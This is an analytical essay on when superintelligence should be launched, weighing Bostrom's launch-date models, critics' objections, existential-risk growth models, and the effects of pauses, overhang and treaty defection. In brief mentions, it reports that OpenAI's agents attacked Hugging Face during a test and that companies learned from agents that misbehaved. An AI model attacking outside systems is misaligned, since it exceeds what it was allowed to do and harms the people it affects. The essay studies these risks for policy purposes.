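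People alive today would rarely gain from a delay until 2100. At Bostrom's death rate, only about 16 per cent of them would still be alive by then. Even if the delay removed all danger, it would raise their life expectancy only if the risk of launching now were above about 82 per cent. With a 3 per cent discount rate, that threshold falls to about 43 per cent, though a shorter delay might be better than waiting until 2100.

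### Whose interests should set the date?

The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, an 80-year-old with a 5 per cent chance of dying within a year gains from a year's delay only if the delay cuts that risk by more than about 4 percentage points. For a healthy 20-year-old, the threshold is about 0.06 points. People who are poor or in pain have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

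Many philosophers and economists think policy should give extra weight to the worst off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor would mostly benefit from it, but he gives no dates. He also considers the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. On that view, by contrast, much later dates would be best, because an early launch would risk young people's normal lifespan for extra years of little value.

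Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that many old people want to go on living, though it is little help in judging how much anyone would value a thousandth year.

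### Reach capability quickly, then pause

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after developers build a system capable of superintelligence, before they deploy it widely. Researchers who could previously study only weaker systems can then test the system itself and use it to help with their research. Progress slows once they have solved the easier problems.

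In one of his schedules, the risk falls at 5 per cent a year for the five years before such a system exists. Once the system exists, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years, then 25 per cent for one year, 5 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years with the system, which would take nearly 13 years at 5 per cent a year.

With this schedule, the best pause between building the system and deploying it is 9 months if the initial risk is 20 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent, and 5 years if it is 95 per cent. If people could also shorten the five years before the system exists, at a risk of 20 or 50 per cent they would do best to skip all five and pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom advises developing the system quickly and slowing down before deploying it.

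He also considers people who don't know how dangerous the system is but can test it. They do better to choose when to launch based on the test results than to fix a date in advance. In the same schedule, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduces the average risk at launch from 20 per cent to 17. In another schedule, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because people can launch early when the results are good.

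This advice depends on how much safety researchers would learn from the finished system, and Bostrom's rates are assumptions rather than measurements. It also requires the system to be fairly safe before deployment, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A company that used a new system for its own AI research could also cross the self-improvement threshold without releasing anything. A pause would therefore have to restrict use inside the company as well as public release.

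Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early and achieved nothing, people might refuse to pause later, when pausing would help more. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, the resulting overhang could let AI advance abruptly when the pause ended. A pause could also become permanent without anyone intending it, if each new group of decision-makers preferred to wait a little longer.

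He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, shorter than most of the pauses that are optimal in his models. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Does the calculation count the right things?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects that disclaimer. He accuses Bostrom of encouraging a rush to superintelligence while leaving himself room to say he only worked out what one moral view implies. Häggström cares about future generations, whom Bostrom's paper excludes, and thinks Bostrom should answer for publishing this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for later.

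Bostrom has told other critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can learn by examining each part separately. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the paper's slogan and surgical analogy are easy to quote without this qualification.

Another critic raised a harder case, in which launching superintelligence would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent lives of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, the same as for a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, so the simplest model treats the two as equally good. Most people would call the certain killing monstrous, even though it guarantees survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom replied that the model ignores how gains and losses are distributed, and that setting out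 to kill people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance. Those are reasons someone might reject the certain killing, but not reasons to find the gamble on everyone's lives attractive.

People also want things that life-years don't measure. They may want their children to flourish, humanity to continue, or the world to remain one they understand. Häggström suspects that few ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Someone who refused that risk and cared only about lifespan would have to value 1,400 healthy years at barely 1 per cent more than an ordinary remaining life. People who refuse more likely care about something else as well.

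Bostrom does consider concern for other living people. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. He accepts that people also want the world not to end, but says that this wish belongs in an impersonal analysis. That seems wrong to me

 as a division of the subject, because a wish held by living people is part of what matters to them, even when it concerns people who don't yet exist.

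### Would the medicine arrive, and for everyone?

Bostrom assumes in his models that death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds. Yet he argues elsewhere in the paper that medical advances from slightly weaker AI would take years to reduce deaths, because new treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. A similar lag after the launch would reduce the number of people who benefit, but it would not make delay much less harmful, since each year's delay would still postpone the treatments by a year.

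Unequal access would matter more. If only one person in ten received the treatments and the rest lived ordinary lives, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching would fall from 97 per cent to 77 per cent, or from 44 per cent to 7 per cent with a 3 per cent discount rate. The models also leave out futures worse than death, such as one in which whoever controlled superintelligence enslaved everyone else. Including those would lower these thresholds further.

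Doctors might also learn to slow ageing without superintelligence, in which case far fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom tests this by letting the yearly risk of death fall to 1 in 1,400 once a capable system exists but before anyone deploys it. In the schedule described above, with an initial risk of 80 per cent, the best pause rises from 2.2 years to 7.4, or to 22 if the discount rate is 1.5 per cent. Critics object that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though his main results assume that none comes. Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would justify a later launch, but says it has been slow so far.

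### Who may accept the risk?

A patient decides whether to have an operation, but a few companies or governments could launch superintelligence on behalf of everyone. Häggström thinks they should first get informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, and Häggström considers the omission elitist.

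Delay arguably also imposes a risk on people without their consent, since those who die during it never agreed to wait. But a failed launch would be irreversible for everyone, whereas a majority that chose to wait could change its mind a year later, after about 62 million deaths at most. This difference supports asking for consent before a launch, even though some of the people with most to gain would not live to see the result.

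## Would delay lower the total risk of catastrophe?

A long delay would be very bad for people alive today, because many of them would die before it ended. But to someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live, delay matters mainly because it changes the probability that humanity survives to have a long future. It could raise that probability by giving alignment researchers more time, or lower it by leaving the world exposed to other dangers for longer.

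### Why a small risk outweighs a long delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began by estimating how many lives are lost by delaying space settlement. Our galaxy's supercluster, Virgo, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. He estimated that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computer operations a second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could therefore support 10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lived for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would lose 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Even if only biological people count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is more than 10¹³ lives a second.

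Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these figures seem to be a reason for the fastest possible progress. His reason was that extinction would forfeit the whole future, while a delay forfeits only a little of it. If the future would last a billion years, with each year equally valuable, a delay of 10 million years would lose one percent of its value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain the same amount. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom estimated that a one-point cut is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

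The number of lives per second cancels out of this comparison, so the result depends on how long the future would last, not on his guesses about stars and computers. If he is right about that length, waiting the 74 years until 2100 would in itself lose almost nothing, and a delay is worthwhile if it makes an existential catastrophe even slightly less likely. Bostrom's term covers extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically limits what intelligent life from Earth could achieve.

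### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes two kinds of risk. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition, such as having large nuclear arsenals. Transition risk, also called step risk, occurs once, when the world passes from one condition to another. The main example is the arrival of superintelligence. Delay adds state risk but can reduce transition risk if people use the time to prepare.

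Let s be the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence. Let a(D) be the probability that superintelligence causes one if people launch it after D years. If a successful launch ends the other dangers, the probability that humanity survives is

(1 − s)^D × (1 − a(D)).

Another year of waiting multiplies the first factor by 1 − s, so it raises the probability of survival only if

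(1 − s) × (1 − a(D + 1)) > 1 − a(D).

For delay to lower the total risk, a must therefore fall by more than s(1 − a)/(1 − s), which is about s(1 − a) when s is small. The rule for people alive today has the same form, with their yearly death rate in place of s.

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* offers a rough value for s, though it rests on one person's judgement. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six and the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten. The difference is 6.7 per cent a century, or about 0.07 per cent a year if spread evenly. His separate estimates for the other dangers add up to slightly more, between 0.08 and 0.09 per cent a year.

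With s at 0.07 per cent and a at 10 per cent, another year of delay lowers the total risk if it cuts a by more than 0.0007 × 0.9, or 0.063 percentage points. If s is ten times larger, the cut must exceed 0.63 points. The table applies the full formula to longer delays.

| Length of delay | AI risk must fall from 10% to below (s = 0.07%) | AI risk must fall from 10% to below (s = 0.7%) |
|---|---|---|
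| 1 year | 9.94% | 9.37% |
| 10 years | 9.4% | 3.5% |
| 50 years | 6.8% | No cut is enough |
| 74 years | 5.2% | No cut is enough |

At the lower value of s, a delay until 2100 is worthwhile if it roughly halves the risk from AI. At the higher value, a delay of more than about 15 years cannot be worthwhile, because by then the other dangers would have added as much risk as AI posed at the start.

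Counting future people can make the best delay much longer. If a 20 per cent risk from AI falls by a tenth with each year of delay, the best wait is about 32 years when s is 0.07 per cent. For people alive today, the best wait in the same case is about 11 years at the world's actual death rate. If s were 0.7 per cent, close to that death rate, the best wait for humanity as a whole would also be about 11 years.

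### Which dangers would build up during a delay?

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) used rough numbers to compare the risk that delay removes with the risk it adds. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates for nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics, asteroids and similar dangers, he put state risk at 0.003 per cent a year, or about 3 per cent over 1,000 years. If those were the only other dangers, waiting would reduce risk about 300 times as fast as it added any.

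Most of the danger outside AI comes from other new technologies. Ord gives engineered pandemics a one in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen dangers of human origin another one in 30, and other such dangers one in 50. Together these come to about 8 per cent, close to his figure for AI. Spread over the century, they add about 0.08 per cent a year, still far less than the one percentage point McAleese expects from alignment research.

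McAleese says that speeding up AI would be better than delaying it if each year without superintelligence added more than about 1 per cent to the other risks. Under the survival formula, this threshold is about 2 per cent when the risk from AI is 50 per cent, because half of the worlds lost to other dangers during the delay would have been lost to AI anyway. His conclusion would also hold if his guess about the benefit of alignment research were much too high. With his other numbers, the formula requires a year's work to cut the risk by only 0.04 percentage points, so a cut of 0.1 points would be enough.

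Total risk also depends on the order in which technologies arrive, which averages can obscure. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk and other new technologies together carry 8 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and then makes the others safe, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of survival. If the others come first, humanity has the same chance only if the risk from AI has fallen to 2.2 per cent by the time it is launched. McAleese therefore thinks that acceleration might reduce total risk if other technologies are more dangerous than AI, or if the danger from them is growing. He also advises against delays of centuries, because alignment research might bring smaller gains once researchers have solved the easier problems.

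Bostrom's proposal of differential technological development would change the order in which technologies arrive without speeding up AI. People would slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, for example by restricting the engineering of pathogens while funding vaccines. They could then delay AI without exposing the world to every other new danger in the meantime. This would need a great deal of international cooperation, which a war could make impossible.

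### Could slower progress be more dangerous?

A delay caused by general stagnation would slow protective technologies too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that this could make a catastrophe more likely. In their basic model, the yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The total risk that accumulates is

∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Slower progress means more time at each level, and so more risk. If the world takes 50 years to pass through a stretch of technology with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the total is about 5 per cent. At half the speed, the passage takes 100 years and the total is nearly 10 per cent.

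If technology permanently stopped advancing, the yearly risk would never fall, and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. How soon it came would depend on the size of the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 0.1 per cent a year for the present, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. At that rate, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years. At the 0.003 per cent a year that McAleese uses for state risk, the chance would be 97 per cent, so humanity would have plenty of time to end the stagnation.

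In this model, progress leads to safety only if some later level of technology is much safer than today's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect this because richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Risk would first rise with technology and then fall, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. In their main example, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain is modest, although Aschenbrenner had warned in an earlier version that "even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail the future of humanity".

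The case for speed is weaker if the danger comes from making discoveries rather than from living with them. If each discovery carries a fixed risk, the pace doesn't change the total, and stopping is safest because it avoids the remaining discoveries. If haste adds danger, the safest pace lies between stopping and full speed. Suppose that progress at the normal pace carries a 1 per cent risk from the time it takes (state risk) and a 4 per cent risk from haste. At half the pace, each becomes 2 per cent, so the total falls from 5 per cent to 4. At a tenth of the pace, the total rises above 10 per cent, nearly all of it from the time taken. The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), states that the safest growth rate is above zero whenever there is any state risk. The paper adds that this rate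 "may easily be high".

All this concerns technology as a whole, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing a particular dangerous technology could reduce risk. They also give an example in which faster growth is disastrous. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, and safety measures that improve with time alone divide the risk by (1 + t)². The yearly risk is then proportional to (1 + t)^(k − 2). Its sum over all time is finite if k is below 1, which leaves some chance of survival, and infinite if k is above 1, which makes catastrophe certain.

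Much of the disagreement with McAleese is about whether time or technology makes the world safer. In his estimates, the risk from AI falls with each year of research, whatever happens to the rest of technology. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, a year without progress doesn't reduce the risk. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that the case for acceleration probably fails if AI makes the peak of the risk curve high enough. But if the height of the peak depends only on technology, waiting doesn't lower it, and passing it quickly is still best. The objection works if people can use the wait to lower the peak, or if passing it quickly is itself dangerous, and both seem likely for AI.

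In predicting that wealth will bring safety, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that policymakers balance safety against consumption in the best possible way. They acknowledge that severe and lasting policy failures could reverse the result. An AI race in which few rules bind the leading companies could well be such a failure.

### How much risk would faster growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk might be worth accepting in return for prosperity. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction. Under these assumptions, society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10/1 = 10 years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption, and the figure rises as people get richer.

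How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one in three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent rather than 1, they should never start.

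Jones then considers AI that brings a single risk at launch. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting in return for different benefits.

| γ | 10% growth a year | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because consumption can improve a life only so much. Longer lives justify much more risk because, Jones argues, people can weigh deaths avoided directly against deaths risked.

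If AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk. For infinite consumption, it falls to 3.1 per cent when γ is 2 and 0.9 per cent when γ is 3. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent. This is because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. In another example, the number of births each year is fixed, so doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, which would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent. If resources rather than death rates limit the population, longer lives would not add people in this way, and the case for accepting such risks would be much weaker.

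Jones compares using AI with not using it, and acknowledges that he leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Even a risk low enough to accept today could be worth reducing first. He suggests that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further before applying calculations like his.

### Would aligned superintelligence end the other dangers?

The survival formula assumes that a successful launch removes all other existential risks. McAleese thinks it would, because an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to prevent them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for preparing early for many challenges, and considers a similar idea as an objection, that people can leave the other problems to superintelligence if it is aligned. But an aligned system might serve owners who use it to build weapons, and a pandemic could strike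 before anyone had put the system's defences in place.

If the yearly risk after a launch is s₁ rather than zero, another year of waiting helps when a falls by more than about (s − s₁)(1 − a). If superintelligence removed half of the other risks, the required fall in a would be half as large as when s₁ is zero. If it removed none of them, any reduction in the risk from AI would justify waiting, because waiting would add no danger. If it made the world more dangerous by making highly destructive weapons easier to invent, delay could help even without progress in alignment.

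Lasting danger would also undermine Bostrom's argument about the distant future. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. In a simple version of the problem, if the yearly risk stayed at 0.07 per cent for ever, humanity could expect to last only about 1,400 more years. Cutting the risk at launch by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about 14 years instead of 10 million. Anyone who relies on Bostrom's figure must therefore believe that the yearly risk will eventually fall almost to zero. Superintelligence might bring it down, but that is a reason to launch it at some point rather than to hurry.

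### Does the risk from AI fall with time?

Waiting can make superintelligence safer only if people learn something useful in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. He starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate that going at full speed from AI that automates all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts would take 18 months and carry a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. The group thinks that strict safety rules could reduce the risk to 40 per cent. Gan treats these rules as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to achieve this reduction, each month of research would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all the danger that follows.

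If the year's research achieved nothing, the pause would raise the risk only from 75 to about 76 per cent, because the models in use at that stage are not very dangerous. An early pause is therefore worthwhile in this scenario even if safety research would probably fail. A more ambitious plan would devote all of a company's computing power to safety for a year, and most of it during the development that followed. This would cut the risk to 8 per cent even if research were about 30 per cent less productive than in Gan's central case. These results depend on judgements that other forecasters reject. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk of a catastrophe from AI at between 5 and 10 per cent.

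AI also creates state risk. In Gan's scenario, half of the danger at any moment comes from operating the current model and half from building a stronger one. A pause removes only the second half. If a company paused just before the end of the 18 months but kept its latest model running, it would face a risk of more than 40 per cent in the first month. The value of s therefore depends on when a delay begins, and a late pause might help only if people also switched off the most dangerous models.

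The risk at launch could even rise over time. A war might push governments into a careless race, or cheaper chips might let less cautious groups build superintelligence. In either case, launching sooner gives a lower total risk under the formula, however small the other dangers are.

### What if the launch never comes?

On Bostrom's view, a temporary delay does almost no harm, but a permanent one could do nearly as much harm as extinction. By his conservative figures, a civilisation that never left Earth would support only about one ten-trillionth of the people who could live in the supercluster. Some longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, therefore argue that people should fear never developing advanced AI as well as a disaster caused by it. They think that without AI, humanity might never settle other stars, protect itself from every natural disaster or end scarcity.

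This argument holds only if advanced AI is practically necessary for such a future. If people could settle space without it, even over many thousands of years, its absence would be only another delay. The argument also depends on valuing the future mainly by its size. Someone who cares more about how well people live than about how many there are could find a stable, comfortable civilisation on Earth far better than extinction.

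For those who accept the argument, the chance that a delay becomes permanent belongs in the calculation. If that chance is q, the probability of a large future is

(1 − q) × (1 − s)^D × (1 − a(D)).

Suppose that a 50-year delay cuts the risk from AI from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, and that s, the annual risk of catastrophe from other causes, is 0.07 per cent. The delay is then worthwhile only if q, the chance of never launching, is below about 5 per cent. If the delay instead cuts the risk from AI from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, q can be as high as 42 per cent. Conditions for ending a ban therefore matter most to people who think the danger from AI is moderate, because even a small chance of never launching could cancel what they gain by waiting.

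## Does it matter whether the delay is accidental or deliberate?

Delay makes superintelligence safer mainly by giving people time to learn how to control it, but some causes of delay slow that learning as much as they slow AI. A worldwide slump in research would slow alignment work along with everything else, whereas a treaty against training more capable models could let alignment researchers continue their work. The treaty could therefore improve safety much more than a slump that delayed superintelligence by the same amount of time.

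### The same ten years from different causes

Suppose AI would reach the self-improvement threshold in 10 years at full speed, but researchers need 15 years to develop methods that would make it safe to cross. Without a delay, the world would cross it with a third of the safety work unfinished.

If all research runs at half speed, the threshold comes in year 20 and the safety methods are ready in year 30. By year 20, safety researchers have done 10 of the 15 years of work required, so the same third is missing. If governments instead halt only AI capability work for 10 years, the threshold still comes in year 20, but the safety methods are ready in year 15, five years before the world needs them.

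Let c be the average speed of capability research and s the average speed of safety research, each as a share of full speed. The methods arrive in time if

15/s ≤ 10/c, or s/c ≥ 1.5.

A general slowdown reduces the speed of safety research (s) and capabilities research (c) by the same proportion, so the ratio of s to c stays at 1. The halt keeps s at 1 and lowers c to an average of 0.5 over the 20 years, which raises the ratio to 2. Funders could raise the ratio to 1.5 without any delay if they could make safety research 50% faster.

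The ratio depends on which research an obstacle slows, and intention affects it only indirectly. Suppose a chip shortage cut capability research to half speed but safety research, which uses fewer chips, only to three-quarters. The ratio would be 1.5, so the threshold and the safety methods would both come in year 20. A badly drafted ban that also stopped most alignment research could do worse than this accidental shortage.

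Bostrom's principle of differential technological development generalises the point. He argues that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so he would judge a policy by how it changes their relative speeds.

Bostrom argues that even if every important capability will eventually be developed, it still matters when, by whom and in what circumstances. He is replying to the many scientists who object that holding back a technology is futile because someone will develop it anyway. He also notes that people rarely make this objection to an increase in a field's funding, although it would apply equally well, since the extra money is wasted if researchers elsewhere will do the work anyway.

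### Slowing everything at once

Bostrom imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything. This would change only the units in which we measure time, and history would take the same course. Sandberg (2018) makes the same point, arguing that people notice time mainly through how things change relative to each other. *The basic argument*, on the EA Forum, applies similar reasoning to economic growth, which brings both man-made dangers and their solutions closer.

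A real slowdown would affect some kinds of research more than others. Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013) argued that slow growth favours safety. He thought safety research consists largely of insights that build on one another, so extra people can't speed it up much, while capability research divides more easily among many teams and gains more from computing power. A poorer world would therefore slow capability research more, and he preferred a deadline of 2055 to one of 2035.

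The worked case shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that the speed of research is proportional to effort raised to the power λ, and that a long depression cuts effort in every field to a quarter. If λ is 0.5 for capability research, it runs at half speed and reaches the threshold in year 20. If λ is only 0.25 for safety research, it runs at 71 per cent of full speed, and 94 per cent of the safety work is done by year 20. Safety researchers finish in time if λ for their field is below about 0.21.

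Katja Grace, who replied in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, thinks Yudkowsky has the direction of the effect wrong. Commenters on his essay raised other doubts. A cold war between the United States and China would slow growth, but governments would spend heavily on research with military uses. People in a stagnant economy might also take more risks with technology to restore growth, and listen less to anyone urging caution. Donors might cut funding for safety research first. If safety research fell to a third of its normal speed while capability research fell to half, more than half of the safety work would be missing at the threshold.

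Yudkowsky's premise is also out of date. In 2013 safety research was mostly theory done by a few people. Much of it now consists of experiments on large models, which many teams can run at once if they have enough chips. A general slowdown would probably delay this work about as much as it delayed capability research, so the half-speed case is a reasonable starting point.

### Safety research may need stronger models

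Selective halts are also difficult if safety and capability research are coupled, which in Bostrom's sense means that developing one tends to lead to the other. If the best safety methods come from experiments on large, very capable models, halting capability work would deprive safety researchers of the models they need.

Suppose the last 5 of the 15 years of safety work require a model that developers could build after 8 more years of capability research. A 10-year halt that began immediately would let researchers finish the first 10 years' worth, but they would then have to wait until year 18 for the model. They would have only two years to study it before the threshold in year 20, so a fifth of the work would still be missing, compared with a third without a halt.

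If the halt began in year 8 instead, the model would already exist. Researchers would finish in year 15, and the threshold would still come in year 20. A late halt of the same length would therefore do more for safety, provided that people could study the model without causing a disaster and governments could still impose the halt. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom advises building a capable system quickly and then pausing, because he similarly expects safety research to be most productive once the system exists. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls the paper a striking change from the caution of his 2014 book, though the change comes partly from his counting only existing people.

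An accidental obstacle is unlikely to begin at the best moment. A slump or a war could begin long before researchers had models worth studying, and nobody could postpone it until year 8.

### Time to decide

Bostrom also imagined a lever that slows technology and large political and cultural changes while daily life goes on at its usual pace. He thought that such a delay, lasting a decade and starting when other dangers were low, would add little risk and could leave people much better prepared. How much better depends on whether they can learn what they need by thinking or only through experience. If a new weapon were about to give every future war a one in ten chance of ending civilisation, people might need decades of experience to learn to live in peace, and quicker thinking would not replace those decades.

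He saw alignment as a different kind of problem, one that calls for foresight and theory. On that view, researchers' progress by the time superintelligence arrives matters, however many years it took. Experience has mattered more than he expected, since companies have learned a good deal from agents that misbehaved. But companies gain this experience by using models, so they gain less of it in years when no better model appears.

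Laws and institutions do adapt partly on fixed schedules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. The American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring the regulator to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

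Suppose governments need 12 years to pass AI laws, train inspectors and agree on how to share power, however fast research moves. At full speed, AI reaches the threshold two years before they are ready. Either kind of ten-year delay gives them eight years to spare. A general slowdown therefore helps institutions even when it doesn't help alignment. The AI Futures Project appeals to this kind of benefit in its July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

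MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To show what that would mean, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Less than a year would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

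People would not think ten times as fast, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the situation to living through the century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but people would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do. The paper claims only that people would struggle to make decisions quickly enough, not that rapid progress would be worse overall. It recommends settling some matters beforehand, such as the legal status of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. Agreements to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will end up with most of it.

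A delay before the threshold gives people more time for such preparations, but it doesn't lengthen the period of rapid change that follows. A century's worth of change that takes ten years is just as compressed whether it begins in 2036 or 2046. An obstacle that continued past the threshold, such as scarce chips or a speed limit, could spread the change out. If the same change took 20 years, the missile crisis would last 62 hours instead of 31. A pause that ended in a sudden leap would compress the change further.

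### What piles up during a pause

The usual reason to fear a sudden leap is overhang, the unused chips or methods that accumulate while a ban holds AI back. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates this with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so developers could train far larger models as soon as it ended, and AI would advance extremely fast until it caught up with the available hardware.

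In the worked case, the safety methods come five years before the threshold, so the 10-year halt still works if overhang saves developers less than five years. At recent rates, training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so a normal year multiplies the product of the two by 15. The table assumes that, on the day the halt ends, developers can use everything that has accumulated.

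| What continues during the 10-year halt | Gain available at the end | Years of progress saved | Threshold comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 | Year 20 |
| Computing power grows 49% a year | 54-fold | 1.5 | Mid-year 18 |
| Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year | 14,000-fold | 3.5 | Mid-year 16 |
| The same, and algorithms improve at half their usual rate | 3.4 million-fold | 5.6 | Year 14 |

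The threshold comes before the safety methods only in the last row. The other rows still allow enough time, though much less than the 10-year halt might suggest. The assumption of instant use is pessimistic, because large training runs take months and developers would have to learn how to use so much computing power. But researchers may have more trouble than expected with safety methods they have never tested on such large models.

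Overhang also makes the crossing itself more dangerous. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom argues that people would have less time to respond, would find it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach, and would face more competition from small projects, which may care less about safety. He thinks a faster transition could have one advantage, because a single project would be more likely to end up in control and could then prevent conflict among rivals. Some people would object to one project having that control. AI Impacts adds that safety researchers would have less time with each new generation of models, and society less time to get used to it.

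Accidental delays mostly leave less overhang than deliberate ones. A chip shortage leaves no idle chips, because developers use every one they can get. Algorithms that work well only at large scale might accumulate, but researchers would struggle to discover them without enough chips for testing. In a general stagnation, chips and methods improve slowly, and developers use each improvement as it comes. A war that destroyed chip factories would also leave no surplus, unless military laboratories had made secret progress.

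Governments can limit overhang under a treaty by restricting chip production and algorithm research as well as training, as MIRI's draft does. They could also raise a compute cap in steps instead of removing it all at once. Both measures add to the burden of the restrictions by making them broader or longer.

The evidence that overhang leads to rapid catch-up is thin. AI Impacts looked for technologies that stalled while one of their main inputs kept improving and then leapt forward, and it found no clear case. It counts land speed records as a partial example, but the rapid growth did not last and few people worked on the problem. The American navy's growth between the world wars looked similar, but the other great powers' navies did not grow this way, and the size of a navy depends more on international tension than on technology. This record is only a weak reason to doubt the worst predictions,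 because hardly anyone has banned progress in a technology while leaving its inputs free to improve, and AI developers can use extra computing power far more quickly than a shipyard can use extra steel. The pauses by AI companies in 2026 lasted only weeks, too short to settle the matter.

### How each delay ends

Governments can choose the conditions for ending a treaty. In the worked case, if safety research went badly and needed 22 years instead of 15, governments could extend the halt by two years, and the threshold would come in year 22. Nobody could extend a chip shortage by two years to give safety research more time. People could see the end of a shortage coming, though, because new chip factories take years to build.

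A treaty can also end by defection. A secret project that ignored the halt from the first day would reach the threshold before year 15 only if it worked at more than two-thirds of full speed. At full speed, it could start as late as year 4 and still reach the threshold before the safety methods were ready. Secrecy would slow the project down. If other governments discovered it, they might abandon the treaty and race to catch up. The treaty would then have gained time but given the lead to the project least likely to use the safety methods carefully.

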